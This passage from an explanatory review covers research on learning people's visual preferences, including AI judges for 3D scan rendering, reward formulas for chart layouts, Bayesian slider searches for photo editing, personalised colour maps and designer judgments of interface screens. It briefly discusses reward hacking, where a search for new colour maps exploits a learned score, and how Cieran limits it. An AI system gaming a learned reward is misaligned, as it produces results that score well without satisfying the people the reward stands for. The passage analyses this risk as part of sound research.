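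A single model of average taste may also be the wrong goal when people agree this little. The team lists modelling personal preferences as future work, and Cieran, the colour-map tool, already fits a reward to one person at a time.

### An AI judge for 3D scans

For some displays, researchers have replaced the human rater with an AI model. A CT scan is a block of numbers, one for each point in the body. To turn it into a picture, software needs a transfer function, which assigns a colour and an opacity to each value. Making the values for skin nearly transparent and those for bone solid white reveals the skeleton. Gallagher (2023), in *Automating User-Preferred Camera Placement for Volume Rendered Scientific Visualization*, shows the same effect in a simulation of the Earth's mantle, where the picture is a solid block until most of the values are made nearly transparent and coloured structures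 appear inside it.

Finding a good transfer function by hand takes a lot of trial and error. *Text-based transfer function design for semantic volume rendering* (2024) describes a method that adjusts the transfer function until the picture matches a written description, as scored by CLIP, the model behind many image rewards. Many different transfer functions can get a high CLIP score, so the method needs extra constraints.

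Wang, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *What You Think Is What You Get*, use a vision-language model to compare pictures instead. Their system, later renamed IntuiTF, represents a transfer function as a row of bumps along the range of data values. Each bump has a position, width, height and colour, and its height controls opacity. The search then repeats four steps:

1. Software creates a group of transfer functions and makes a picture with each.
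2. The vision-language model compares pictures in pairs for visible detail, separation of structures, colour harmony and fit to the user's request.
3. The results update an Elo rating for each picture, and pictures with similar ratings meet in the next round.
4. Software picks mostly high-ranked transfer functions, swaps some of their bumps' properties and makes random changes to produce the next group.

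The system favors higher-ranked pictures more strongly over time. In a group of 32, the top-ranked picture is about twice as likely to be picked as the 16th at the start, and about 12 times as likely by the end. A group of that size needs 112 comparisons per cycle, or more than 3,000 over 30 cycles, which is more than any user would make for one picture.

To check the AI judge, Wang and colleagues recruited 28 doctors and medical students to compare pictures of a foot, a head, a chest and teeth. They measured the chance that the judge and a randomly chosen participant would pick the same picture. This chance was 78% with GPT-4o as the judge and 74% with Gemini 2.0 Flash. For choices based on information entropy, a standard measure of how varied a picture's content is, it ranged from 36% on the foot to 66% on the chest.

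Disagreement among the participants limits how high these scores can go, but the pictures also ranged evenly from good to bad, which made many pairs easy to compare. A search soon has to choose among pictures that are all fairly good, and the study didn't test the judge separately on those.

People also didn't evaluate the search itself. The same kind of AI judge that guided the search scored its results. The other evidence is three worked examples, including a flame in the colours of Van Gogh's *The Starry Night*.

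Hand-made formulas can still be useful for narrower choices. Gallagher tested how well several of them predicted which camera angle people preferred for nine scientific datasets. The best formula combined the variety of visible data, depth and shading, and was correct up to 66% of the time.

### A hand-made reward against AI judges

*VisPuzzle*, from August 2026, is evidence that a well-designed formula can beat a general AI judge. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *VisPuzzle*, built a system that combines several charts into one display, such as line charts of each country's Olympic medals beside bar charts of medals by sex. It searches for the design with the highest reward:

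reward = 0.3 × task relevance + 0.5 × clarity of layout + 0.2 × visual consistency

The team chose these weights by trying different combinations instead of fitting them to comparisons with the logistic loss. Task relevance measures whether the charts show the patterns the user asked about. An AI model, Gemini 3 Flash, rates visual consistency from 1 to 5. Clarity combines four measures, one of which checks whether important charts get more room:

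balance = exp(−KL(importance, space))

If one chart has 70% of the importance and another has 30%, but each gets half the space, the balance is 0.92. It reaches 1 only when each chart's share of the space equals its share of the importance.

Twenty people, most of them computer scientists, compared 60 pairs of designs, and the majority's choice counted as correct. The reward matched the majority's choice on 80.0% of pairs, compared with 60.0% for GPT-5.2 and 58.3% for Gemini 3 Flash. Both differences were statistically significant.

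That comparison favoured the reward in two ways. The participants had to judge by relevance, clarity and looks, the same three qualities the reward measures. And the AI judges rated each design separately, while people saw two side by side.

In a second experiment, participants chose the best of VisPuzzle's top five designs for each task and rated it. They liked the designs they chose, giving them average scores between 6.2 and 6.4 out of 7. The study didn't include designs by a human designer or another program, so it doesn't show whether people would prefer VisPuzzle's.

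### Whether people read a preferred chart more accurately

A chart has to inform as well as look good, so a reward fitted to people's taste could favour charts that mislead. Wu and colleagues give the example of smooth line charts, which look better but misrepresent the values between data points. They didn't test whether people read LQ2's charts correctly, reasoning that layout usually has little effect on how well people read ordinary bar charts, though they acknowledge that it matters more for some other kinds of chart.

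The best evidence that people prefer chart formats they read more accurately comes from *Task-Based Effectiveness of Basic Visualizations* (Saket, Endert and Demiralp, 2017). In this study, 180 people answered questions using tables and bar, line, pie and scatter charts. Each person did one of ten kinds of task, such as finding the largest value, and then ranked the five formats for that task. Formats that produced more correct answers tended to rank higher, with a correlation of 0.68. Faster formats also tended to rank higher, but the link was weaker, with a correlation of −0.43 between time taken and preference.

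One exception was judging whether two quantities were correlated, where people preferred bar charts to scatterplots although scatterplots gave more accurate answers. They also liked tables for several tasks where tables were slow or inaccurate. Some participants said they had simply chosen what they knew.

The correlation may not apply to LQ2 or the network drawings. Saket and colleagues asked people which format they preferred for a task they had just completed, so the participants knew which formats had given them trouble. LQ2's raters judged how the charts looked and never had to read a value from them.

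The wording of the question seems to matter. In *Learning Objectives, Insights, and Assessments* (2021), people who knew what a reader was supposed to learn from a chart tended to prefer the designs that worked better. But a statistical model combining four sets of preferences explained only 18% of the differences in how much the designs improved readers' accuracy.

Asking people which chart is more readable doesn't test how well they can read it. *Subjective visualization experiences* (2023) found that 68% of respondents favoured both colour and vertical bars when asked about readability, and 51% did when asked about trustworthiness. Orientation had twice as large an effect on trust when two charts were otherwise identical as when they also differed in other ways. This may help explain why LQ2, whose raters saw several settings change at once, found almost no overall preference between horizontal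 and vertical bars.

Some popular features plausibly help readers. Das, Pelia and colleagues (2026), in *What Catches the Eye*, showed 65 people pairs of mock newspaper pages with graphics about unemployment. Adding marks at 50% and 100% raised a graphic's chance of being chosen by 35 percentage points relative to the average, while leaving out both the marks and a national figure for comparison lowered it by 42 points. Switching between red and blue made almost no difference. The study didn't test comprehension either, so it's unclear whether people preferred graphics with the marks because they understood them better.

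Reading accuracy is easy to check, unlike taste, because a question such as "Which bar is tallest?" has a right answer. A chart system could combine a preference score with a separate score for correct readings, as the Arena image generators combined preference with a checklist. Wu and colleagues call for measuring preference and accuracy together, which would mean asking the same raters to use each chart before choosing between them.

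## Colour maps and photo sliders fitted to one person

LQ2 and the network-drawing models each learned one score from many people's choices. Someone editing a holiday photo only needs a result that suits their own taste, and won't answer a thousand questions to get it. Methods for one person therefore learn while that person works, often from fewer than 20 choices, and show the result immediately.

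A common method is preferential Bayesian optimisation. It models how much one person likes different slider settings, tracks the model's uncertainty, and uses both to decide which options to show next. The exoskeleton wearers who compared step lengths took part in this kind of search.

### From one choice to the next question

*Sequential Gallery for Interactive Visual Design Optimization* (Koyama, Sato and Goto, 2020) applied the method to a photo editor with 12 sliders. Three control brightness, contrast and saturation, and the other nine adjust red, green and blue separately in the shadows, midtones and highlights. The sliders affect the picture in combination, so setting them one at a time doesn't work well. Even ten sliders with ten positions each allow ten billion combinations.

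Users can't rate a photo reliably until they know what the other settings can do, so they pick favourites instead, and software works out a score from their picks.

Write g for the user's unknown liking for each combination of slider positions. If the screen offers m photos, the chance of choosing photo i is

P(i) = exp(g_i) / (exp(g_1) + … + exp(g_m))

With two photos, this is the Bradley-Terry model. A photo with a lead of 1.1 has a 75% chance of being chosen over one rival, but only a 38% chance of being chosen over five rivals that it leads by the same amount.

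As in the exoskeleton search, a Gaussian process estimates how much the person will like each combination of slider positions and how uncertain that estimate is. Each choice updates the estimates for similar settings. The software also estimates how quickly the person's liking changes along each slider, because a small change in brightness may matter as much as a large change in the blue of the shadows.

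To choose what to show next, the software looks for settings with a high expected improvement:

expected improvement of x = average of max(0, g(x) − g(best so far))

The average is taken over all the values of g(x) that are plausible under the model. Suppose the best photo so far scores 1.0. If another photo is nearly certain to score 1.1, its expected improvement is 0.1. A third photo might score 0.2 or 1.4 with equal probability. Its average score is only 0.8, but its expected improvement is half of 0.4, or 0.2, so the software shows that one. It may become the new best photo, and if it scores badly, the user has lost only the time it took to glance at it.

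### Twenty-five photos at a time

Earlier versions of the method showed two photos per round, or gave the user one slider that ran from the best settings so far to the settings with the highest expected improvement. Sequential Gallery offers a flat, two-dimensional slice of the 12-slider space instead. Each round has four steps:

1. The software puts the best settings so far at the centre of the slice.
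2. It puts the settings with the highest expected improvement at one corner, and their mirror image at the opposite corner.
3. It places the other two corners on a line at right angles to the first, choosing the direction that gives the highest expected improvement on average across the slice.
4. It shows the slice as a five-by-five grid of photos. The user clicks the best one, and the grid zooms in on the quarter of the area around it. The round ends after four clicks.

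The software then records that the user preferred their final pick to the centre and all four corners. In the first round, the slice runs in a random direction because the software has no choices to learn from yet.

Koyama and colleagues first tested this with mathematical functions in place of a user, on problems with 5 to 20 settings and 50 trials per condition. After any number of rounds, slices were closer to the best answer than single sliders were. Choosing the slices by expected improvement also eventually beat choosing them at random, but on the 20-setting problem the difference was not significant in the first ten rounds.

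Six people, five of them self-described novices, then used the photo editor. Each edited two photos for 15 rounds, imagining they would post them on social media, and pressed a button when satisfied. They pressed it after 5.36 rounds on average, or about 80 seconds at 14.8 seconds per round. One person never pressed it for one of the photos, having liked the original from the start.

That is quick for 12 unfamiliar sliders, but nobody edited the same photos with ordinary sliders or ready-made filters for comparison. The study also didn't test random slices. Since people were satisfied so early, seeing a wide range of photos may have helped them as much as the model did.

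The method assumes that a person's taste stays fixed, but one participant reported choosing by "criteria that I didn't have at the beginning". Koyama and colleagues suggest letting users discard old choices when their goal changes. They also warn that Bayesian optimisation works poorly with more than about 20 settings, and that their grid suits only designs a person can judge at a glance.

### A colour map as a path

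A colour map assigns colours to numbers. On a heat map, for example, pale might mean few cases and dark many. In *Cieran*, Hong, Sunberg and Szafir (2024) treat a colour map as a path through a three-dimensional space of colours. Their tool runs inside a data analysis notebook and shows every option on the analyst's own chart.

The path can pass through any of 512 colours, spread evenly over a colour space called CIELAB, in which distance roughly matches how different two colours look. The analyst names a colour that the map must include, and the software then shifts or rotates 222 expert-designed maps so that they pass through it. The path may go from one colour to another only if one of these adapted maps does, and every step must lead to a darker colour.

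The reward is a weighted sum of nine features. Eight each measure the path's distance from a different point around the edge of the colour range, such as strong green or greenish yellow. The ninth measures whether the saturation is mainly in the light colours or the dark ones. Cieran learns the weights from 15 comparisons between expert maps, using the same Bayesian update as the driving studies. For each comparison, it finds two plausible but very different sets of weights and shows the map that each would score highest.

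These weights are enough to rank all the expert maps. To create a new one, Cieran uses Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that estimates how much reward will follow from each step. After moving from colour s to colour a, it updates its estimate:

Q(s, a) ← 0.9 × Q(s, a) + 0.1 × (reward + highest Q available from the next colour)

Nearly all the reward comes at the end of the path, because whether colours go together depends on the whole map. Each step subtracts 0.01 from the reward, which discourages detours. Every estimate starts at 100, far above the total reward possible for any path, so the software favours steps it hasn't tried and explores widely. It tries 10,000 paths in about four seconds and keeps the best one that isn't already in the expert collection.

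Learning improves the search only slightly. Hong and colleagues scored paths using the participants' learned weights. The best path averaged 0.565 with Q-learning that started from high estimates, 0.550 with random moves, and 0.471 with ordinary Q-learning. The scores depend mostly on the expert maps, which limit where a path can go.

### Ranking maps and creating them

Twelve social and physical scientists tested Cieran by designing colour maps for a figure in a journal paper. Each completed three rounds with a colour of their choice, and each round took about two minutes. After the 15 comparisons, they ranked four maps without being told which was which: the new map and the expert maps that Cieran had placed first, in the middle and last.

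Hong and colleagues fitted a model to these 36 rankings that extends Bradley-Terry to more than two items. Its estimates imply the following chances.

| Pair of maps | Chance that people rank the first one higher |
|---|---|
| Top expert map against new map | 58% (not significant) |
| New map against middle expert map | 66% |
| New map against lowest expert map | 94% |
| Top expert map against middle expert map | 73% |
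| Top expert map against lowest expert map | 96% |

Fifteen answers were therefore enough to sort the expert maps in roughly the right order for each person. The evidence for creating new maps is weaker. The new map came first in 12 of the 36 rounds, when chance alone would give 9. It didn't differ significantly from the top expert map, but with so few rankings, the true chance that people prefer the expert map could be anywhere from about 43% to 71%.

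Creating new colour maps with a learned score is harder than ranking expert ones. When Cieran ranks expert maps, a designer has already made every candidate presentable, so the nine features only have to capture what this user likes. Searching for new maps also risks reward hacking. Hong and colleagues reduced this risk by building new maps only from steps in expert ones. They also enforced some rules of good design instead of learning them, so every map darkens steadily and its colours change at an even rate.

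Ranking expert maps is a safer use of the score than creating a new map. But Cieran shows the new map alongside the ranked expert maps, so users can easily ignore it if it's poor, and it was the favourite of the four a third of the time. The study didn't compare either kind with the software's default colour map or with one the scientists would have picked from a gallery themselves.

The participants' comments support fitting the score to one person. Of the 14 participants, including two colour experts from the pilot, seven favoured vivid maps or maps with several hues, and seven avoided large changes of hue. Three disliked yellow and another specifically liked it. They agreed only that the colours for low values should stand out from the white background.

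A popular or personally pleasing colour can still be hard to read. *CatPAL* (Tseng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) fits Bradley-Terry scores to whether people answered questions about scatterplots correctly, rather than to their preferences. It scores 39 colours and 39 shapes on how well they distinguish categories in seven tasks, such as finding the tightest cluster or the most outliers. The best set of colours depended on the task. The accompanying tool lets users name colours they like, then uses the crowd's accuracy to recommend sets that should also be easy to read.

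### A person in place of a policy

The photo editor searches for one set of slider positions instead of training a policy as RLHF does. Only the person who will use the result judges the search.

This greatly reduces the danger of reward hacking. If the model overrates garish colours, the next grid contains a garish photo, the user picks something else, and the model lowers its estimate. New comparisons corrected Christiano and colleagues' reward models in the same way, but here the task takes only a few rounds, and the user can stop at any photo they like. The method doesn't need a penalty for moving away from a starting point.

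Cieran is a partial exception because its Q-learning tries thousands of paths without querying a person. But it uses what it learns to find a single map, and the analyst then makes the decision.

The drawback is that each new photo or user requires a new search. The photo editor's Gaussian process takes slider positions as input, not the picture, so settings found for a snowy field may ruin a portrait.

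### Borrowing choices from earlier users

*Efficient Visual Appearance Optimization by Learning from Prior Preferences* (Li, Liao and Holz, 2025) tested whether one person's choices can shorten another person's search. Its method, Meta-PO, stores the Gaussian process from each earlier session and uses all of them to help choose the grids for a new user.

All the stored models start with equal weight. After each choice, the software checks whether each stored model and the new user's own model rate the same photo higher in each pair the user has compared. Stored models that match more often get more weight. For someone who likes slightly warm photos, the models of earlier users with similar taste therefore count more than those of users who made their photos strongly orange.

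The stored models also lose influence over time. The value of showing settings x is

(1 − d) × expected improvement for the new user + d × weighted sum of improvements under the stored models

where d is 1 for the first three rounds and then falls to 0. In those early rounds, the new user's choices affect the search only by changing the weights and by setting the centre of the grid. Later the search depends on the new user's model alone. In simulations, weighting stored models by agreement left a final shortfall about half as large as weighting them by how confident each one was.

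The main study used the same 12 photo sliders as Sequential Gallery, with 36 people in three groups. Everyone edited 16 computer-generated landscapes, four for each of four themes, and chose one of 25 versions in each round. They continued for 15 rounds and marked when they were first satisfied. The first group worked without earlier data, and its sessions supplied the stored models for the other two.

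| | No earlier data | Earlier users, same themes | Earlier users, other themes |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Themes | Warm, cold, golden hour, blue hour | Warm, cold, golden hour, blue hour | Winter, summer, pastel, vintage |
| Searches that ended in satisfaction | 76.6% | 97.4% | 95.8% |
| Average rounds to satisfaction | 9.54 | 5.86 | 7.41 |

When the themes were the same, using earlier users' choices shortened searches by an average of nearly four rounds. The averages exclude failed searches, which were most common without earlier data, so they understate the benefit. Counting each failure as 15 rounds would give averages of roughly 10.8, 6.1 and 7.7 rounds. People with access to earlier data were also more satisfied with their photos.

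This is good evidence that a model of one person's preferences can help another person who has the same goal, but it doesn't show how much of the help comes from shared taste. The stored models also contain more basic information, such as which sliders make a landscape look warm and which settings ruin it. An ordinary "warm" filter built from the first group's favourite settings might have given the second group much of the same head start, but Li and colleagues didn't test one.

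The result for other themes is less certain. The third group finished faster than the first, but it edited for winter, summer, pastel and vintage, and nobody tried those themes without earlier data. They may be easier than the first group's themes. Some are also close to the old ones, since a wintry photo is usually a cold one. Li and colleagues acknowledge that stored models could slow down a search for a very different goal, such as a cold picture when all the earlier users had wanted warm ones.

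The number of rounds also depends heavily on the task. The six people in the 2020 study were satisfied after 5.36 rounds without any earlier data, fewer than Meta-PO needed with such data. But they zoomed in through four grids per round and could make the photo appealing in any way they liked, while Li and colleagues' participants had to match a theme. Because of differences like these, round counts can only be compared meaningfully within one study.

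A smaller study applied Meta-PO to the lighting of a living room in virtual reality. Users moved through each slice with a joystick to adjust seven settings that controlled a lamp's position, colour and brightness. Four people worked without earlier data and averaged 6.85 rounds to reach a warm or cold look they liked. For six others, the method also used the first four's choices, and they averaged 4.05 rounds for the same themes and 5.33 for two new ones. Everyone was satisfied within 15 rounds. With ten participants, Li and colleagues did no significance tests, so the result only suggests that the method works outside photo editing.

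### How the interface asks

All of these searches need people to answer in a form the software can use. In *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, Ou, Mayer and colleagues (2026) compared six ways of asking. They wrote the paper in 2022 and posted it in October 2026.

The study analysed 360 people, half of whom adjusted the colours of photos with five hidden settings. The other half steered a language model's summaries of news articles. Each person used one of these interfaces:

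- rating a single result on a slider
- choosing between two results, with ties allowed
- rating several results, each on its own slider
- ranking several results without ties
- ranking several results with ties
- placing several results on a scale from "terrible" to "excellent", which gives both their order and the distance between them

Every interface also had an "I don't know" option. People could stop after the first few rounds if they were satisfied; otherwise, the search ended after 20 rounds.

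Rating one result at a time was the weakest method, taking significantly more rounds than choosing between two or rating several, for both photos and text. This supports Koyama and colleagues' decision not to ask for ratings, but the problem seems to come from judging each result alone, since people who rated several photos together could compare them.

On photos, placing the results on a labelled scale led to higher scores than any other interface. These scores were either the user's own ratings or the optimiser's estimates of them. Users also felt that they had given clearer feedback, with a rating of 83 out of 100 compared with 69 for choosing between two results. But they were not significantly more satisfied with the finished photos. Ou and colleagues claim the same advantage in scores for text summaries, but by the statistics they list, those scores were not significantly higher than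 with either kind of plain ranking.

The interfaces also didn't all use the same optimiser, because no single one could handle every kind of answer. Some of the differences between rating, choosing and ranking may come from the optimisers. The three ranking interfaces shared an optimiser, though, which makes the labelled scale's lead over plain ranking of photos more convincing.

Ou and colleagues recommend the labelled scale when a person can answer only a few questions. When speed matters, they recommend a choice between two results, because looking at more results makes each round longer. They argue that measuring preferences is first an interface design problem and then a modelling problem, in RLHF as well as in slider searches.

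### Which settings to search, and who decides

In *Learning Feasibility-Aware Latent Spaces for Preference-Based Exploration of Procedural Automotive Wheel Designs*, Owaki, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) used a program that draws car wheels from nine settings. Only 30,502 of its 2.45 million combinations passed their checks for gaps, protrusions and structural problems. In a search over the original settings, users would often waste comparisons on wheels that nobody could build.

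The team trained a neural network on the usable wheels to describe each one with five numbers instead of nine, then searched over those five. In a study with 40 people, users got closer to a target shape and saw more usable suggestions than with the original settings. Having fewer settings was not enough by itself, since in simulations a smaller space learned from all the wheels, good and bad, made both results worse. Because participants were trying to reach a given shape, the study measures how easily they could steer the search and provides little evidence about whether they would like the wheels they found.

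Users also lose some control when they steer by making choices. Owaki and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment by Chan and colleagues in which novice designers explored more options and found better designs with an optimiser's guidance, but felt less in charge and less able to express themselves. The one self-described expert in the Sequential Gallery study asked for the ordinary sliders alongside the grid. Some of Cieran's users doubted their own judgment and wanted the software to decide more for them, while others wanted to adjust individual colours themselves.

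## Interface screens judged by professional designers

Several research teams have asked professional designers to judge interface screens, because companies pay designers to decide how such screens should look. Unlike an edited photo, which only has to please the person editing it, a login page is the same for everyone who opens the app.

### Learning from damaged web pages

*UIClip* (Wu, Peng and colleagues, 2024) used very little of designers' time, which is expensive. Their software visited nearly 300,000 web pages and made damaged copies of each, for example by swapping colours, fading text into the background or disturbing the spacing. The researchers treated each original as better than its damaged copies, which produced 2.3 million training examples without any human judgments. UIClip is a small CLIP network that scores a screenshot by how well it matches the words "well-designed"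 followed by a description of the screen.

Twelve designers, some with little industry experience, compared 892 pairs of screens. Without training on their answers, UIClip picked the better screen in 75.1% of test pairs. Half of the test pairs came from the designers and half from a set of damaged web pages. UIClip was right on 87.1% of the damaged web pages, which implies only about 63% on the designers' pairs. Adding the designers' comparisons to the training data lowered overall accuracy to 73.9%, possibly because there were too few comparisons.

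The designers also disagreed with each other. On ten pairs that they all judged, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.37, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means the agreement expected by chance.

### Twenty designers, 600 pairs

For *DesignPref* (2025), Peng, Bigham and Wu used GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to generate 400 mobile screens, four for each of 100 written descriptions. Four screens make six pairs, so there were 600 pairs. Twenty designers, each with at least a year of professional experience, judged all 600. They marked one screen as "better" or "much better" and couldn't declare a tie. Each designer took about 90 minutes, or about nine seconds per pair.

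Two designers preferred the same screen 62.4% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so their agreement was about a quarter of the way from chance to perfect:

alpha = (0.624 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.25

The designers agreed on both the winner and the strength of the preference only 38.6% of the time, partly because they used the rating scale differently. One designer chose the milder rating, "better," for 6% of pairs, and another chose it for 99.5%.

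Even so, the designers agreed more often than they would have by guessing. They split 10 to 10 or 11 to 9 on only 106 of the 600 pairs. If all twenty had chosen at random, they would have split that evenly on about half the pairs, or nearly 300.

Agreement also varied by type of screen. It was highest for forms, at 72.1%, and between 66% and 68% for lists, phone diallers and search pages. It was between 54% and 57% for login pages, terms and conditions, cameras and media players. Peng and colleagues suggest that designers agree more when a screen has a structured layout and a clear main action. Login pages don't fit this explanation well, since most have an obvious main action. Each figure comes from only about 30 pairs, because the comparisons were spread across 20 types of screen.

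### Why designers chose opposite screens

Thirteen of the designers returned to explain their choices on the 106 most divided pairs. GPT-5 grouped their 1,378 explanations and found four recurring disagreements:

- Some designers wanted a calm screen with a few options, while others wanted more information in one view.
- Some trusted light, neutral colours, while others found dark or saturated ones more premium.
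- Some liked large photos and illustrations for their warmth, while others thought that they distracted from the task.
- Some wanted one prominent button, while others wanted more features within reach and found sparse screens underpowered.

The designers' explanations are more useful than a vote alone. For example, if half the designers want a denser screen, an app could offer a compact view. But the designers wrote their reasons after seeing their earlier choices, and people can often find a reason for a choice they barely cared about. Peng and colleagues also noticed designers changing their answers while deciding. The dataset can't fully separate lasting differences in taste from one person's uncertainty when choosing.

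### One designer's labels or everyone's

If the differences last, a model trained on one designer's choices should predict that designer's choices better than a model trained on everyone's. Peng and colleagues first tested this by fine-tuning a version of UIClip that had not been trained on human ratings. They trained each personal model on one designer's labels for 360 pairs, and the pooled model on all 7,200 labels from the 20 designers. Both kinds of model used a margin loss like the one in LQ2, the bar chart model, with a larger margin when the designer had marked a screen "much better".

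The other test used retrieval, which leaves a model's weights unchanged. For each new pair, software found the eight most similar labelled pairs and added them to a vision-language model's prompt, along with the designers' answers. The personal version used one designer's answers, and the pooled version used the average across all 20 designers.

The table shows how often each model predicted which screen a designer preferred, on 120 held-out pairs per designer.

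| Model | No designer labels | Everyone's labels | One designer's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| UIClip, fine-tuned | 55.1% | 57.5% | 60.2% |
| GPT-5, retrieval | 57.7% | 57.6% | 58.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, retrieval | 53.7% | 56.2% | 56.5% |
| Qwen3-VL 235B, retrieval | 55.4% | 55.8% | 56.8% |
| Qwen3-VL 30B, retrieval | 54.8% | 54.8% | 56.2% |

Personal labels gave the best result in every row, although the pooled UIClip model had 20 times as many labels. They beat pooled labels by only 0.4 to 2.7 percentage points. These margins are averages over the 20 designers, and the paper gives no individual results, so it doesn't show that a personal model was better for every designer. On 120 pairs, 2.7 points is about three extra correct answers, and one designer's result could easily vary by more than that by chance.

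The advantage in fine-tuning also depended on data about how strong each preference was. A personal model trained only on which screen won scored 57.2%, slightly below the pooled model trained with the strengths. On predicting both the winner and the strength, the pooled model scored 41.2% and the personal model 34.4%. Two designers agree 62.4% of the time, so another designer's answer would have predicted a designer's choice better than any of the models did.

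### Eight questions for a new designer

Few people would label 360 pairs before using an app. *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* (Peng, Das and colleagues, 2026) reuses the same 12,000 judgments so that a person needs to label only eight. A later revision of the paper describes the 20 participants more loosely, as people with "a certain level of UI design knowledge".

The method treats a new person as a mixture of the earlier designers. Every designer starts with the same weight. After each answer, the Bayesian update from the driving studies gives more weight to designers likely to have answered the same way. The software chooses the questions that should reveal the most about which designers the new person resembles. To predict a choice, it finds 100 similar pairs and takes a vote using the designers' weights.

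The team tested this by treating each of the 20 designers in turn as the new person. Accuracy was about 61% before any questions and 62% after eight. A shared model with no information about the person did at least as well as DesignPref's personal models, which scored 60.2%. The tests weren't identical, but this suggests that the pooled UIClip model had made poor use of what the designers had in common.

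Twelve new designers then judged finished screens. Each described their taste in writing and answered eight comparisons. GPT-5.2 followed the written description to generate 16 candidates for each of 20 screens, and the mixture model picked one. Its picks won 60.4% of their comparisons with the other methods' screens. The win rate was 50.9% when an AI judge read the description and picked from the same candidates, 47.5% when the description guided generation but nothing picked the best result, and 41.3% without a description.

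People clearly liked the screens this system chose, but the study doesn't show how much the eight answers contributed, because it had no condition in which the shared model chose a screen without them. Those answers added only about one point of accuracy in the earlier test, so much of the benefit may have come from standards that most designers share.

### Turning repairs into comparisons

A designer who must choose between two bad screens can't explain how to fix either one. Wu, Swearngin and colleagues (2026), in *Improving User Interface Generation Models from Designer Feedback*, a study first released in September 2025, tried feedback closer to designers' everyday work. Twenty-one designers at a large technology company, with between 2 and more than 30 years of experience, spent 10.5 minutes on each of four methods:

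- **Ranking:** The designer chooses the better of two generated screens, which gives a comparison directly.
- **Commenting:** The designer lists a screen's faults. A language model rewrites the code to fix them, and the rewritten screen counts as the winner over the original.
- **Sketching:** The designer draws boxes or points on the screen and attaches a comment to each. Software finds the code for each marked area, and a language model rewrites the page as before.
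- **Revising:** The designer edits the screen in design software. The edited screen counts as the winner over the original, without any AI rewriting.

To check the quality of these comparisons, six members of the research team chose the better screen in each of a sample of pairs. They didn't know which screen the designer had preferred or which method had produced the pair.

| Feedback | Comparisons collected | Researchers agreed with the designer's side |
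|---|---|---|
| Ranking | 1,063 | 49.2% |
| Commenting | 152 | 57.3% |
| Sketching | 181 | 63.6% |
| Revising | 64 | 76.1% |

Ranking produced nearly 17 times as many comparisons as revising in the same time, but the researchers agreed with the rankings no more often than chance. This was because UIClip had already removed the worst screens, leaving many close pairs, not because the designers ranked carelessly. A revision, by contrast, pairs a screen with a version that an expert has deliberately improved. The lower agreement for comments is also partly due to the language model, which may have handled vague requests, such as better "information hierarchy", poorly.

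A reward model may learn little from a comparison with an obvious winner, so higher agreement doesn't necessarily make a comparison more useful for training. Wu and colleagues therefore trained a generator on each kind of feedback to see which produced better screens.

### Code on one side, pictures on the other

The generator in this study is a language model that turns a description, such as "a checkout page for a bookshop", into HTML, the code a browser uses to display a page. The designers and the reward model judge a screenshot of the result, not the code. The study therefore shows that a language model can be trained on visual preferences, but it's weaker evidence that RLHF works for systems that don't produce text.

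Wu and colleagues fine-tuned UIClip separately on each kind of feedback to make four reward models. About half of the training pairs came from UIClip's own scores instead, so that the training data would still include some bad screens. The generator, Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, wrote 32 pages for each of about 11,600 descriptions. A browser turned the pages into screenshots, and the reward model scored them. For each description, the team paired the code of the top-scoring page with the code of another page chosen at random. They then used ORPO, a method related to DPO, to train the generator to favour the better code.

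### Whether the new screens were better

The same six researchers judged the generators' screens, again without knowing which model had made them. In 405 comparisons, they preferred both the generator trained on sketches and the one trained on revisions over the original generator. The one trained on sketches did best, but not significantly better than the one trained on revisions. Training on comments or rankings brought no improvement, and the generator trained on rankings came last.

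UIClip also improved the generator without the new designer feedback. Wu and colleagues think it helped the generator avoid obvious faults such as overlapping text. Part of the gain over the original generator therefore came from damaged web pages, not from the 21 designers.

In a second round, the sketch-based reward model improved two other language models, and one of them, Qwen3-Coder, then beat GPT-5 by a significant margin. This is impressive for 181 annotated screens, though GPT-5 dates from 2025 and is no longer a leading model. The round didn't include versions trained with UIClip alone, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the sketches. The judges were members of the team. They saw only still images, so a page could win even if its menu was hard to use.

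Li, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Revision-Based Learning from Interactive Experience and Feedback*, tested working websites instead. Twenty-four users tried to complete tasks on AI-generated sites, and an AI model checked the recordings for signs of trouble. A coding agent fixed the problems, and the team worked its fixes back into the steps that had originally produced the site. They then trained two language models to imitate the corrected steps, without a reward model.

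Six people compared the resulting sites and could use both before choosing. Training on the recordings raised one language model's Elo rating from 1,007 to 1,014 and the other's from 997 to 1,023. These gains imply win rates of only about 51% and 54% over the original models, and the margins of error overlapped. But an AI agent's task success rate rose from 83.7% to 90.8% on one model's sites and from 78.8% to 84.8% on the other's. The users' written comments were less effective than the recordings, perhaps because people don't notice or mention everything that slows them down.

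### What experts add

Expertise doesn't seem to make people agree more about how things look. DesignPref's designers agreed 62.4% of the time, compared with about 64% for the crowd workers who judged bar charts and 65.3% for ImageReward's annotators. These groups judged different material, and nobody has asked a crowd to judge DesignPref's 600 screens, so the figures don't show that designers agree less than other people. PosterReward's tests left out pairs that divided the experts, which can make experts seem to agree more than they do.

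Experts agree more on questions with clearer answers. *Enabling Creative Exploration for Vibe Design Agents* (2026) cites a benchmark in which professionals agreed closely on technical execution and on whether a design followed its instructions, but not on its appeal. An AI judge with a checklist can also do well on such questions, and *Learning Design Taste through Verifiable Synthetic Environments and Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports one that agreed with experts on more than 90% of pairs. As with image reward models, that figure depends heavily on how different the two designs in each pair are.

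Designers are worth hiring mainly because they can explain what's wrong with a screen and fix it. A crowd worker might notice that a checkout page hides the total price, but would probably find it harder to redesign the page. This advantage is plausible but untested, since Wu and colleagues didn't ask non-designers to make the same revisions.

Repairs are also more useful than rankings when designers disagree. One designer might highlight the total in colour, while another moves it to an emptier part of the page. If they had to rank the two solutions, their votes would cancel out, but the reward model can learn from both repairs that the total needed to be more visible on the original page. The generator still has to choose one solution, and the repairs don't help with that choice any more than the votes would.

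## Watercolours, CAD sketches and 3D faces: three sources of reward

Besides paying designers to judge and repair screens, a team can get a reward for a visual task by reusing a score that someone else trained on other pictures, using a program that checks the design, or relying on one person's choices. Three projects from 2025 and 2026 tried these options on watercolours, engineering sketches and 3D faces.

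### Painting with code

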